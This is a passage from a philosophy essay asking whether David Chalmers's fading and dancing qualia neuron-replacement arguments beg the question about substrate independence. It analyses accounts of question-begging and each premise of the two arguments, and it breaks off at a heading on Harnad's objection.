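# Do the fading and dancing qualia arguments beg the question about substrate independence?

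## Background: functional organisation, substrate independence and begging the question

The fading qualia and dancing qualia arguments are thought experiments about what a conscious being can be made of. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons a few at a time with silicon chips that do the same job, and argued from the intermediate stages that the person's experience would stay the same. His argument, if it works, establishes substrate independence, the thesis that any system with a brain's pattern of cause and effect has that brain's experiences, whatever the system is made of.

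Critics reply that Chalmers begs the question, because people would grant his premises only if they already thought that abstract causal organisation captures a mind and its links to the world. To judge this charge, we need precise statements of both the thesis and the charge, and the charge is harder to state precisely.

### What experience depends on

Most parties accept that experience depends on the physical in some lawful way, and Chalmers starts from there. Physicalists and dualists disagree about whether the laws hold necessarily, so that consciousness is nothing over and above the physical process, or contingently, like the law of gravity. Chalmers sets that dispute aside and asks what sort of physical property the laws link to experience. Some people have proposed biochemical properties and others quantum-mechanical ones. He proposes functional organisation, with chemistry mattering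 only insofar as it sustains that organisation.

A dualist can accept this answer as easily as a physicalist can, and Chalmers calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism. The natural opponent holds a biological theory of consciousness, on which experience requires living or neural material, or processes found only in such material.

### Functional organisation, grain and isomorphs

A functional organisation is a pattern of causal dependence that leaves the materials open. According to Chalmers, one specifies it by giving:

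1. a number of abstract components;
2. for each component, a number of possible states;
3. a system of dependency relations, which fix how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on previous component states.

For example, a system might have two components, A and B, one input and one output, each either on or off. At each tick of a clock, A copies the input, B copies A's previous state, and the output comes on if A and B differed just before the tick. A description of the system's functional organisation includes nothing else.

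| A now | B now | A next | B next | Output next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | same as input now | off | off |
| off | on | same as input now | off | on |
| on | off | same as input now | on | on |
| on | on | same as input now | on | off |

The result is a change detector. If the input switches in either direction and then holds steady, the output comes on two ticks later, for one tick. A plumber could build it from two tanks, with full as on and empty as off, and floats that work the valves. An engineer could build it from transistors, with high and low voltages for the two states. A physical system realises the organisation when it divides into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, and the causal relations among the parts match the whole table, including rows that never come up. Two lamps on separate timers might blink through the correct sequence, but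 they would not realise this organisation because lamp B's state would not depend on lamp A's.

The table doesn't specify what switches the input on, which could be a pressure plate or a light sensor. Critics dispute whether a description of a mind can leave out its surroundings in the same way.

Every physical system has many functional organisations, because it can be divided into parts and states in many ways. Grain is how fine the division is. The tank device has a coarser description as a single part with four states, and a far finer one in which every litre of water makes a different state. Chalmers suggests that the brain's two hemispheres probably realise some simple two-component organisation, which is too coarse to be of much use. He requires a grain fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough,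 though a coarser level might be too. This requirement mentions only behaviour, so if experience depends on something finer than whatever fixes behaviour, that something is excluded from the organisation from the start.

Two systems are functional isomorphs when they share a functional organisation at this grain and are in corresponding states. Chalmers requires corresponding states because his sleeping twin might otherwise count as his isomorph while having none of his experiences.

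Chalmers's precise version of substrate independence is the principle of organisational invariance, on which any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to that system's. This is much stronger than the claim that a silicon system could be conscious in some way, because it implies that if a person sees red, her isomorph has the same experience of red. But the principle is also narrow, since it doesn't settle whether a machine is conscious if its organisation is unlike that of any known conscious being.

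### Natural possibility

A state of affairs is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is naturally possible if the actual laws of nature allow it, which is a much stricter condition. (Chalmers also calls this "empirically" or "nomologically" possible.) A rocket that travels faster than light is logically possible but not naturally possible, because relativity forbids it.

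Chalmers concedes early on that a functional isomorph with no experience, or with different experience, seems at least intelligible. He allows that this, with some further assumptions, may be enough to refute the strongest forms of functionalism, such as the view that phenomenal properties are identical to functional properties. It does not refute the invariance principle, which concerns the laws of the actual world, just as describing a coherent world without relativity does not refute Einstein. Similarly, many philosophers judge it logically possible for a physical replica of a person to lack experience, but have no doubt that any actual replica would be conscious.

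Chalmers's argument requires certain scenarios to be implausible as accounts of how nature works, so a critic does not weaken it by pointing out that one can imagine a silicon brain without experience. Nor can Chalmers reach his conclusion from the meanings of words. He notes that it would be circular to rely on analytic functionalism, which treats the link between mind and function as conceptual, in an argument meant to establish that same view. A critic can still fairly ask why those scenarios are implausible.

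### The stand-off over absent and inverted qualia

Opponents of invariance appeal to cases of absent qualia, in which a functional isomorph of a conscious being has no experience. They also appeal to cases of inverted qualia, in which the isomorph has different experiences, such as blue where the original has red.

Arguments for absent qualia usually describe an outlandish system with the required organisation. As Chalmers reports the literature, Ned Block proposed the population of China, suitably organised, and thought it bizarre to suppose that this would produce a group mind. John Searle proposed water pipes or a set of wind machines. Arguments for inverted qualia usually involve colour. A person might make all the colour discriminations that everyone else makes, yet see red things with the experience that others have when they see blue ones. Sydney Shoemaker and Terence Horgan are among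 those who discussed this possibility. The version that threatens invariance adds that the inversion could occur between functional isomorphs. Organisation might then determine whether a system has experience, while something else, perhaps its neurophysiology, determined which experience it has.

Chalmers replies that 10^11 organised neurons seem no more likely to produce consciousness than the population of China does, yet brains are conscious. This seems a fair reply to an intuition, but it only removes evidence for the opponent's view and provides none for his own. An opponent could add that people have an excellent reason to overrule the intuition about neurons, since they are conscious themselves, but no comparable reason to overrule the one about China. Chalmers himself calls the outcome a stand-off, with both positions still open and experimental evidence about consciousness notoriously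 hard to collect.

Chalmers devised the neuron-replacement arguments to break the impasse over absent and inverted qualia, and he offers them as plausibility arguments rather than proofs. He says an opponent can still hold that such qualia are possible, but she must accept more implausible consequences than she expected. He compares the arguments' role to that of Schrödinger's cat, which every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to address, though it didn't settle which one is correct.

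Because Chalmers's claim is modest, he can avoid begging the question without premises that compel someone who doubts invariance to accept it. But she must find the premises somewhat persuasive while she is still in doubt. If only people who already accept invariance see a problem with denying it, the arguments do not advance the dispute.

### What begging the question is

Walton (2006) observes in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question* that "begging the question" often means failing to answer a question in current English. In logic it is a fault in an argument, which Aristotle described in two ways. In the debating contests of his time, one party had to prove a thesis from premises the other party granted, and begged the question by asking the other to grant the thesis itself. In the *Prior Analytics*, begging the question is trying to prove something that is not self-evident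 by means of itself. Philosophers are still divided between these two approaches, the first based on the rules of debate and the second on the order of knowledge.

On the textbook definition, an arguer begs the question by assuming the conclusion in one of the premises. But the premises of any valid argument, taken together, already contain its conclusion, because they cannot all be true unless it is. John Stuart Mill concluded that anyone who doubts the conclusion of a valid argument ought to doubt its premises too. According to Šuster's *Begging the Question* (2020), Richard Robinson decided in 1971 that there is no such fault, and that the only proper objections to an argument are that its conclusion does not follow or that one does not accept its premises. Šuster also cites Augustus De Morgan, who noticed the opposite vice of accusing people of begging the question as soon as one sees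 that a proposition, if established, would establish a conclusion one dislikes. Critics of Chalmers may be tempted to do this, since his premises must lead to substrate independence if his arguments are valid.

A useful test must therefore count some valid arguments as question-begging but not others. The narrowest candidate counts an argument as question-begging only if one of its premises is equivalent to the conclusion, which Walton calls equivalency circularity. In Richard Whately's example, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry, unbounded freedom of speech must benefit the state because it serves the interests of the community that individuals enjoy perfect liberty to express their sentiments. This test is too lenient on its own. Šuster gives the example of arguing that firefighters must be strong men willing to face danger every day, so no woman can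 be a firefighter. The premise has content about strength and danger that the conclusion lacks, but it gives someone who doubts the conclusion no reason to accept it. Chalmers easily passes the equivalence test because none of his premises restates the invariance principle, so the charge against him would fail if begging the question were only repetition.

On most recent accounts, whether an argument begs the question depends on where the support for its premises comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two arguments adapted from John Biro. In the first, all men are mortal and Obama is a man, so Obama is mortal. This does not beg the question, because biology supports the general premise without anyone having to check on Obama. In the second, all members of the committee are old Etonians and Fortesque is a member, so Fortesque is an old Etonian. This does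 beg the question, because nobody could know the general premise without already knowing that Fortesque is an old Etonian. If a bylaw had restricted membership to old Etonians, the second argument would not have begged the question either. The two arguments share a valid form but differ in whether the general premise has independent support.

Accounts of begging the question differ over whether the arguer's own route to the premises matters. Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, classes Biro's account as objective because it depends on how the propositions relate to one another. David Sanford and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defend a subjective account, on which an argument begs the question if the arguer's belief in a premise depends on her belief in the conclusion or on her reason for it. Ritola's illustration is the argument that Jones is a bachelor because he is a man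 who has never married. Suppose a speaker guessed from Jones's appearance that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, forgot the order of events, and now offers the inference as proof. He has argued in a circle, while someone who uses the same words but learned from a municipal register that Jones had never married has not. Ritola keeps both accounts. How Chalmers came to accept his premises matters little here, because the question is whether a doubter has a way to reach them.

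Sinnott-Armstrong adds that which alternatives a reason has to exclude depends on what is in question. Ritola illustrates this with the example of seeing a hand. This is a reason to believe that there is a hand in front of one rather than a foot, but it may be no reason to believe that there is a hand in the external world rather than mere sense-data of a hand. For Chalmers' arguments, the live alternative is a biological theory of consciousness, so a reason for one of his premises has to favour that premise over what such a theory predicts.

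Frank Jackson's account, which Šuster adopts, puts the audience at the centre. Someone who propounds an argument in order to convince offers evidence for the premises, and the hearer may borrow it. Take "Fred is an expert tax lawyer; expert tax lawyers are wealthy; so Fred is wealthy". A hearer who doubts the conclusion because Fred lives modestly should, by Mill's reasoning, doubt that he is a tax lawyer. Yet the speaker may have evidence of Fred's profession that is new to her, and her doubt does not cancel it. Davies (2008), in *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects*, gives the idea in terms of probability. Evidence E supports a premise P, relative to background beliefs B, when

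Pr(P | E & B) > Pr(P | B).

The inequality can hold given the speaker's background beliefs but fail given the hearer's. In Jackson's sense, an argument begs the question when any sane person who doubted its conclusion would have background beliefs on which the inequality fails. A standard candidate is G. E. Moore's proof of the external world, in which he held up his hands and concluded that there is an external world. His visual experience makes it more probable that he has hands if one already believes that such experience comes from external objects, but not if one seriously doubts that there are any. However, James Pryor, as Davies reports, thinks that Moore's justification for the premise does carry over to the conclusion.

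Walton draws on the study of dialogue and reaches a view close to Jackson's. He holds that premises have to give the respondent a reason to accept the conclusion. A circular argument fails because a respondent who doubts the conclusion could come to accept one of the premises only by using the conclusion as support.

A working test is that a premise begs the question against someone who doubts substrate independence if she has no reason to accept it that doesn't depend on substrate independence. In a letter to Peter van Inwagen about free will, quoted by Šuster, David Lewis wrote that an argument does not beg the question merely because an opponent is free to deny its premises, or probably would. Likewise, a biological theorist may reject one of Chalmers' premises even though she had good reason to accept it.

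The test must also not be too broad. Ritola warns against a criterion that makes all deductive arguments suspect, including the argument from "all pieces of metal expand when heated" to the conclusion that this piece will expand. Someone who denies that conclusion must give up a premise, but the evidence from other metals is still evidence for her. The test remains somewhat vague, because nobody has said precisely how much it depends on Jackson's word "sane", and Šuster admits that the notion is elusive.

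### Where a reductio can beg the question

Both of Chalmers' arguments are reductios. He supposes the opposite of what he wants to show, derives something implausible and rejects the supposition. Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a teaching handout, reduces the fading qualia argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If absent qualia are naturally possible, so are fading qualia.
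2. Fading qualia are not naturally possible.
3. Therefore absent qualia are not naturally possible.

A subject whose brain had been partly replaced would have fading qualia if their experience dimmed while their functional organisation stayed constant. The dancing qualia argument has a similar structure. If inverted qualia were possible, a subject's experiences could switch back and forth without the subject noticing.

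Chalmers supposes, without believing it, that an isomorph could lack experience, and his opponent, who thinks this possible, can hardly object. If the argument begs the question, it must therefore do so in the auxiliary premises, which lead from the supposition to the absurdity. Call the supposition S and the auxiliary premises A1 to An. A successful reductio shows that S and A1 to An cannot all be true, so A1 to An alone entail not-S. This is an instance of Mill's observation. Anyone who keeps S must reject at least one auxiliary premise, and that is true of every reductio, good or bad. A reductio begs the question only if the reasons for some auxiliary premise depend on not-S.

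Speaks's two lines leave several such premises unstated. To get from absent to fading qualia, Chalmers must assume that neurons can be replaced without disturbing the functional organisation, and that experience would not disappear all at once. To reject fading qualia, he needs an account of what the half-replaced subject believes about its experience, and the premise that a rational subject would not be so badly wrong about it. One of these premises could beg the question even if the others do not, so a single verdict on the whole argument would be too crude.

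People can also easily confuse a false premise with one that begs the question, but a premise can have either fault without the other. If Chalmers had relied on a mistaken count of neurons, his premise would be false but would not beg the question, because both sides could find the error by counting. Ritola quotes Sinnott-Armstrong's case of a lawyer who presents strong evidence for a client and then closes by arguing that the client is innocent because she is innocent. That premise may well be true, but it begs the question, so the closing argument is worthless.

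Lack of support is harder to distinguish from begging the question, which Ritola treats as a special case of using an unwarranted premise. If neither believers nor doubters of the conclusion have good reason to accept a premise, it is merely unsupported, and new evidence might make it more credible to both groups. If the premise looks well supported to believers only because they already accept the conclusion, it begs the question, and more reasons of the same kind will not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example involving a contested word. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but not everyone agrees that capital punishment is murder, so someone who calls capital punishment murder and concludes that it is wrong assumes the disputed point. Words such as "judge" and "believe" could cause the same problem in an argument about replaced brains if one side defines them in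 purely functional terms and the other does not.

Lastly, a premise can be true because it applies to nothing. "Every silicon isomorph of a person talks as that person does" is true if there can be no silicon isomorphs. Chalmers accepts this consequence for his own principle. He writes that if silicon could not duplicate the function of a neural system, silicon systems would be irrelevant to whether the principle is true. A critic who proved that silicon could not do this would show that the principle does not apply to silicon brains, which are the reason most people care about it, but would not show that the principle is false or that the argument for it is circular.

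## The two arguments, step by step

The idea of swapping neurons for chips predates Chalmers, who calls the first of his two scenarios relatively familiar. It grew out of the dispute over *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in which John Searle argued that a device could simulate the formal pattern of a brain's neuron firings and still lack the brain's causal power to produce mental states. In a commentary, *The ‘causal power’ of machines* (1980), Pylyshyn described what Searle's view would imply if chips gradually replaced a speaker's brain cells, each keeping the input-output function of the cell it replaced. The speaker would probably go on talking exactly as before, but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn, who was writing about meaning rather than felt experience, found this view astonishing.

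Chalmers also lists Steven Savitt's *Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator Reply* (1982) among the precursors. In *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985), Cuda imagined a series of operations in which homunculi, or tiny people, take over the work of a man's neurons, and aimed the story at physicalists who, like Searle, reject functionalism. Chalmers's version depends on what a half-replaced person would believe about his own experience.

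### Fading qualia: the basketball game

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game. Fans are shouting, he can smell junk food, his head is throbbing, and the players wear bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot, his silicon isomorph, is in the same situation, processes the same inputs and behaves in the same way, but by supposition experiences nothing. Silicon is only an example, and any other difference outside functional organisation would serve if it deprived Robot of experience.

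A series of intermediate systems connects the two. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron. Transducers convert the incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal, the chip computes on it, and effectors convert the result back into electrical and chemical outputs. In the next system, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and communicate digitally, so they need no converters between them. As the silicon region grows, it involves biochemistry only at its edge, and in the last system biochemistry plays no essential role anywhere. If glial cells (the brain's cells other than neurons) turn out to be important, they count as components of the organisation and chips replace them too. Every system in the series has a body that supplies its inputs and carries out its movements.

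Chalmers then asks what the systems in the middle experience. His argument runs as follows, with F for "fading".

- F1. The spectator has rich, vivid experience.
- F2. Suppose, for the sake of reductio, that Robot has no experience.
- F3. A series of systems leads from the spectator to Robot. Neighbours in the series differ very slightly, and every system in it is a functional isomorph of the spectator.
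- F4. Along the series, experience either vanishes at one small step or fades through intermediate cases.
- F5. Experience does not vanish at one small step, because that would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature.
- F6. So some system in the middle, Joe, is conscious but has only faded experience. (From F1 to F5.)
- F7. Joe judges his experience to be just as vivid and detailed as the spectator judges his own to be, because the two are functional isomorphs.
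- F8. Joe is rational, and nothing impairs the processes by which he forms judgements.
- F9. So a rational, unimpaired, conscious subject is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. (From F6 to F8.)
- F10. Such a subject is not naturally possible.
- F11. So the supposition in F2 is false, and Robot has experience.

F1 is an empirical premise, and a biological theorist can readily accept it because the spectator has an ordinary brain. The other premises need more support.

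Chalmers supports F5 by pointing out that if replacing one neuron could remove a whole field of experience, switching back and forth between the neuron and its chip would make the field blink in and out. Any particular breaking point, such as 50 percent neural or 25 percent, would also be arbitrary. An opponent might cite nonlinear systems, in which a tiny cause can have a huge effect. Chalmers replies that the effect in such systems still depends continuously on the cause, so some intermediate cause would produce an intermediate effect, which would again be fading. Continuity alone doesn't quite rule out a sudden loss, because neurons are replaced one at a time, and a steep enough curve could fall from full experience to none between one neuron and the next. Chalmers therefore also imagines replacing parts of a neuron, so that a sudden loss would eventually have to depend on a few molecules.

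Joe's experience could fade in many ways. He might see tepid pink and murky brown, or the faintest red and yellow, or almost nothing but black. Chalmers picks one case, in which Joe sees the uniforms as faded pink, hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as the mildest twinge. Joe has also lost many of the distinctions between shades. Both losses follow from F5, because if full brightness or every fine distinction lasted until the final moment and then went all at once, that would be another sudden disappearance. Joe is therefore wrong about the structure of his experience as well as its intensity. He claims to see many subtly different reds where his experience is uniform.

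Joe says the same things as the spectator, exclaiming over the uniforms and complaining about the noise. F7 is the further claim that he believes them. Chalmers derives this from a functional account of judgement, on which functional organisation determines what a subject judges. Searle objects with the case of a patient who knows that he is going blind but cannot stop himself from saying aloud that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not have formed new beliefs if his functional organisation had not changed.

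As Speaks puts it, Joe is fully rational in at least one sense. He draws inferences as well as the spectator does, and he seems perfectly sensible in conversation. F8 needs this sense of "rational". If being rational also required being roughly right about one's own experience, F10 would be true by definition, but nobody who believed in fading qualia would grant F8. Chalmers therefore has to use this weaker sense in both F8 and F10.

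He supports F10 by generalising from familiar cases, in which conscious beings can usually form accurate judgements about their experience unless they are distracted or irrational. When someone falls asleep, her experience fades, but her functioning changes too, and while drowsy she does not believe that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog's poorer experience of colour likewise comes with a poorer ability to tell colours apart, whereas Joe's visual system can still distinguish subtly different wavelengths.

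The argument must rely on Joe because Robot's errors would be less troubling. Chalmers allows that a system with no experience might be badly mistaken about experience, since in a sense nobody is there to be wrong. Joe is conscious, so he can be wrong about his own experience, but Chalmers thinks it implausible that he would be so wrong.

### Why the argument is not a sorites

Some people object that this is a slippery slope, or sorites, argument, which moves from one end of a vague range to the other by steps that each seem harmless. For example, a million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap. In a sorites about brains, the premise would be that swapping one neuron never turns a conscious system into an unconscious one, and the conclusion would be that Robot is conscious because the spectator is.

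Chalmers replies that sorites arguments get their force by ignoring a continuum between two apparent opposites, whereas his argument explicitly allows for a continuum in F4 and then gives independent reasons, in F7 to F10, for thinking that the intermediate cases are impossible. This reply seems right. Under F5, one neuron could not make all the difference, but that difference is between a rich field of experience and nothing, which is quite unlike the difference between a heap and the same heap minus a grain. A critic can still ask whether experience comes in degrees or has vague boundaries, but that is a question about whether F4 is true.

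Chalmers uses the same kind of series to extend the argument to isomorphs made of other materials. Homunculi could replace the neurons one by one, working inside the head or outside it by radio, until the result was essentially the population of China controlling a robot. The homunculi could then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one of them did all the work. The end of this series resembles Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols produces sensible answers without understanding Chinese. Chalmers accepts that such a system would have experience if it preserved the causal organisation, even if that organisation held among marks on paper. The experience would not belong to the homunculus. Since Chalmers offers only a plausibility argument, someone who finds this conclusion absurd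 may count it as evidence that one of the premises is false.

### Why fading alone leaves inversion open

F11 establishes at most that Robot experiences something. Robot might still see blue where the spectator sees red, or have experiences unlike any that people have.

Chalmers explains why the fading argument doesn't work with a blue-seeing isomorph at the far end. The systems in between could have intermediate colour experiences and still be right about a great deal. When one of them claims to see a difference between two shades, or to have an intense experience, it may be right. The experience it calls "red" differs from the spectator's, but anyone who believes in inverted qualia already accepts that. Because intermediate inversion preserves the structure of experience, no system in the series is like Joe, who is wrong about that structure. To rule out inversion, Chalmers needs a case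 in which one subject has both experiences and ought to be able to compare them.

### Dancing qualia: the switch

He constructs one by building a second circuit into a subject's head. This argument also has numbered steps, with D for "dancing".

- D1. Suppose, for the sake of reductio, that the spectator sees red where his silicon isomorph sees blue.
- D2. A series of functional isomorphs leads from one to the other in ten steps, each of which replaces a tenth of the brain.
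- D3. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot turn an experience of red into an experience of blue.
- D4. So two neighbours in the series differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. (From D1 to D3.)
- D5. A surgeon could give one of these neighbours the other's version of the circuit as a backup, with a switch between the two versions. Flipping the switch would leave the subject's functional organisation unchanged.
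- D6. Flipping the switch would change the subject's experience to the other neighbour's.
- D7. The subject would form no new judgement as a result, because the functional organisation is unchanged.
- D8. The subject is rational and is paying full attention.
- D9. So a rational, attentive subject would fail to notice a large change in experience. (From D4 to D8.)
- D10. Such a failure is not naturally possible.
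- D11. So the supposition in D1 is false, and functional isomorphs do not differ in this way.

D3 depends on arithmetic. Points at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent replacement give eleven systems and ten steps. Let e₀ be the experience of the first system, e₁ that of the second, and so on to e₁₀. Let d measure how different two experiences are, in units of the largest difference that a person would fail to notice if she had both. If every step were unnoticeable, each would measure at most 1, and the whole distance could be no more than their sum:

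d(e₀, e₁₀) ≤ d(e₀, e₁) + d(e₁, e₂) + … + d(e₉, e₁₀) ≤ 10.

Red and blue are much further apart than that. If the distance were 40 units, for instance, at least one step would have to measure 4 or more. This holds whether experience passes through purple, grey or something no human has ever experienced. The unit of measurement comes from ordinary people comparing ordinary experiences, so someone who doubts substrate independence can accept D3 as readily as anyone else.

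Chalmers concedes that a dark red and a slightly darker red might have nine intermediate shades between them, with no two neighbours distinguishable. Experience could then shift from one red to the other in ten unnoticeable steps, and the argument would not rule out an inversion this mild. He doesn't see this as a threat, and adds that it would be odd if nature allowed small inversions but no large ones.

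Larger steps would exclude more inversions, but if the switch replaced half the brain, an opponent could say that flipping it created a new person, who would notice no change. Chalmers guesses that replacing 20 or 25 percent might be safe. Colour experience may depend mainly on a small area of the visual cortex. If so, replacing just that area would produce the whole inversion at once, and D2 and D3 would be unnecessary.

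That possibility also helps with a problem that is easy to miss in Chalmers's presentation. He calls the neighbouring pair "me and Bill" and supposes, for vividness, that Bill sees blue, but D4 does not specify where in the series the pair occurs. The large difference might lie between 60 and 70 percent replacement. The subject with the switch would then already be mostly silicon, and a biological theorist might doubt that ordinary facts about noticing apply to such a subject. If replacing a small visual area produces most of the difference, the subject can start with an entirely neural brain.

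The switch acts at the points where the circuit influences the rest of the brain. Flipping it pushes the neural connections out of the way and attaches the silicon circuit's effectors. Both circuits can receive inputs the whole time, so each is always in the right state to take over.

To support D6, Chalmers compares the subject with Bill. Before the flip, the silicon circuit contributes nothing to the subject's processing. After the flip, the subject is physically just like Bill, apart from some idle neurons. A biological theorist could object that these neurons still receive inputs and might go on producing an experience of red. Chalmers can answer this by changing the set-up, because he allows versions in which the flip destroys the neural circuit or the idle circuit is completely isolated. If the flip destroys the neurons, the experience changes only once, but a single unnoticed change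 is enough for D9.

Suppose the subject is looking at an apple on his desk. When someone flips the switch, his experience of the apple turns from red to blue, and if they flip it repeatedly, the two colours "dance" before his eyes. He doesn't jump, exclaim or even lose concentration, because his organisation develops exactly as it would have without the flip. Chalmers derives D7 from a functional construal of judgement, as he did F7. He adds that even someone who rejects this construal should find it implausible that swapping one circuit for an equivalent one could produce a major new judgement such as "My qualia just flipped".

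Chalmers also supports D10 by arguing that denying it would cast doubt on ordinary experience. The brain's molecules change constantly without altering its functional organisation. If experience depended on such details, a normal person's qualia might be dancing all the time. He thinks people dismiss this possibility only because they assume they would notice a significant change, and an opponent who gives up that assumption can no longer use it to dismiss the possibility. The argument is strongest against an opponent who thinks small physical details matter to experience. An opponent who thinks all normal neural tissue supports the same experience could deny that the molecular changes make any difference.

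The switch can also be used against absent qualia. If they were possible, two neighbouring systems somewhere between vivid experience and none would have to differ considerably, and switching between them would make a subject's experience jump from vivid to tepid and back without the subject noticing. In 1995 Chalmers considered the dancing argument more powerful than the fading argument, though Mogensen says in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers has since come to prefer the fading argument. Chalmers admits that the switch cannot test whether qualia depend on a system's speed or history. He also admits that it leaves open an inversion at the unattended edge of the visual field, though he finds it unattractive to suppose that such an inversion would correct itself whenever the subject looked.

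### What a plausibility argument can achieve

Chalmers grades his claims. He calls fading qualia implausible and dancing qualia extremely implausible, and infers that absent and inverted qualia are extremely implausible too. Probabilities make the structure of this inference clearer. For anyone who accepts F3 and F4, absent qualia are possible only if sudden loss or fading is possible, and so

Pr(absent qualia) ≤ Pr(sudden loss) + Pr(fading qualia).

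Someone might start by giving absent qualia a probability of 0.5, then give 0.05 to sudden loss and 0.1 to fading when she considers those possibilities (the numbers are illustrative). Her probabilities are inconsistent, so she has to revise something. She could lower the first figure to 0.15, as Chalmers hopes, or raise the figure for fading, as a convinced biological theorist would. The inequality allows either. The argument has force for her if her low estimate for fading comes from what she knows about people and their judgements. If it came only from a belief that silicon brains are conscious, the argument would beg the question.

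Even if the arguments succeeded completely, they would establish only a law of nature. Chalmers points out that proving fading and dancing qualia logically impossible would still not make it logically necessary that a given organisation produces experience. It would show only that if one system with a certain organisation has certain experiences, every system with that organisation has them. Concluding that Robot is conscious also requires F1, which people know from having experiences, not from logic.

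Chalmers suggests that someone could in principle install the switch in him and let him report the result, but he sees no point in doing so because the result is already known. He would report an unchanging red and become even more convinced of his view. He concedes that this would not be a proof, but says that the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. That seems too strong. His functional organisation guarantees the same report whether or not his experience changes:

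Pr(report of no change | change) = Pr(report of no change | no change) = 1.

By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is equally likely on both hypotheses does not change their relative odds. The subject's report would be evidence against a change only for someone who already accepted that the subject would have noticed it, and that person would not need the experiment.

### Where critics say the conclusion enters

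Critics focus on four assumptions, each of which might presuppose the substrate independence that the arguments are meant to establish. They raise few objections to F1 or to the arithmetic behind D3.

One concerns the requirement in F3 and D5 that the replacements preserve the original functional organisation in each system. Critics who believe that minds depend on their surroundings, bodies or histories say that this organisation omits part of what makes a mental state what it is. Other critics doubt that anything except a neuron could sustain this organisation. Their objection would make F3 false or empty rather than circular.

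In F7 and D7, Chalmers infers from two subjects' shared functional organisation that they make the same judgements. A biological theorist who thinks that experience needs living tissue may think the same about judgement, or at least about judgements concerning experience. She can agree with Chalmers that beliefs depend on physical processes while denying that they depend only on the abstract organisation of those processes.

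F10 and D10 limit what introspection can miss. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, challenges this limit with a model that he admits is too simple. In the model, introspection works through a module near the front of the brain, which receives input from the visual cortex at the back. The switch changes the back of the brain so that experience becomes radically different, but the input to the front stays exactly the same. Schwitzgebel does not find it absurd that introspection would miss the change. If Schwitzgebel is right, we should expect the failure that Chalmers calls implausible, given how Chalmers set up the case.

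Finally, F4 and F5 restrict how experience can end. A biological theorist might hold that consciousness stops below some minimum level of neural activity, or that some systems are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. The dancing argument needs only a large difference between neighbours and doesn't say how experience declines along the series, so it seems to avoid this dispute, though not entirely when Chalmers uses it against absent qualia. If one flip of the switch removed all experience, there would be no conscious subject to overlook the loss, so the mistake would have to come when the switch flipped back and the subject seemed to remember an unbroken experience of red.

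## Whether causal organisation fixes what a subject believes

A common objection to both arguments is that Chalmers assumes from the start that abstract causal organisation captures everything mental. People often repeat it without saying who made it or which premise it concerns. Chalmers would be assuming his conclusion if he assumed that organisation captures experience, but that is not among his numbered premises. He does assume, in F7 and D7, that organisation captures judgement, so we should look for any circularity there. The ordinary spectator believes that his experience is vivid, so Chalmers takes Joe, the half-silicon spectator, to believe the same about his own. He also takes the person with the switch in his head to form no new belief when someone flips it.

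### Properties that survive a change of material

Chalmers gives his fullest reasons for treating belief this way in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2011. His main aim is to show that a system has a mind if it implements the right computation. He calls functional organisation "causal topology", and he calls a property an organisational invariant if every change that preserves a system's causal topology also preserves the property. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, and swapping one kind of causal link for another, such as a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one.

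Most properties are not organisational invariants. An aeroplane can keep its causal topology after it lands, but it is no longer flying. If someone replaced the digestive organs with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, no food would be broken down. Chalmers therefore needs a reason to think that mental properties are different, and he gives separate reasons for two kinds of mental property.

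Psychological properties, such as belief, learning and perception, are the ones that a causal role characterises. Here Chalmers relies on David Armstrong and David Lewis, who analysed mental states by their place in a network of causes and effects. On this kind of analysis, someone believes that there is beer in the fridge if he is in a state that sends him to the fridge when he wants beer, that goes away when he sees an empty shelf, and so on. A system with the same causal topology has a state with the same role, so it has the same belief. (Chalmers makes an exception for whatever the environment contributes, such as the difference between believing something and knowing it.)

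Phenomenal properties concern how a state feels. Chalmers doubts that causal roles can define them, and the only argument he gives in the 2011 paper that they are organisational invariants is a short version of dancing qualia. He first takes belief to be invariant, because of what belief is, and then uses that claim to argue that experience is invariant too. This reasoning is not circular, because the claim that all mental properties are invariant is his conclusion and not, as a critic might allege, one of his premises.

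Chalmers cites Lewis and Armstrong in support, but as he mentions, they think causal roles might define experience as well as belief. Someone who doubts substrate independence can't accept their whole analysis without giving up her doubt, so she needs a reason to accept only the part about belief. I think many doubters have one. People attribute beliefs to explain what others do, and a man who keeps going to the fridge for beer seems to believe there is beer in it, whatever he feels. People who think experience is special often think so because feeling, unlike belief, doesn't seem to be a matter of playing a causal role.

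In the 1995 paper, Chalmers warns that he can't rely on analytic functionalism to establish analytic functionalism. He is considering whether he could strengthen his conclusion from a law of nature to a logical necessity, and the warning is about functionalism concerning experience. It isn't an admission that his argument for a law of nature is circular. He can make that argument without circularity by analysing belief by its causal role and leaving experience unanalysed. The difficulty returns if some beliefs have experiences as parts.

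### Harnad's charge of argument by assumption

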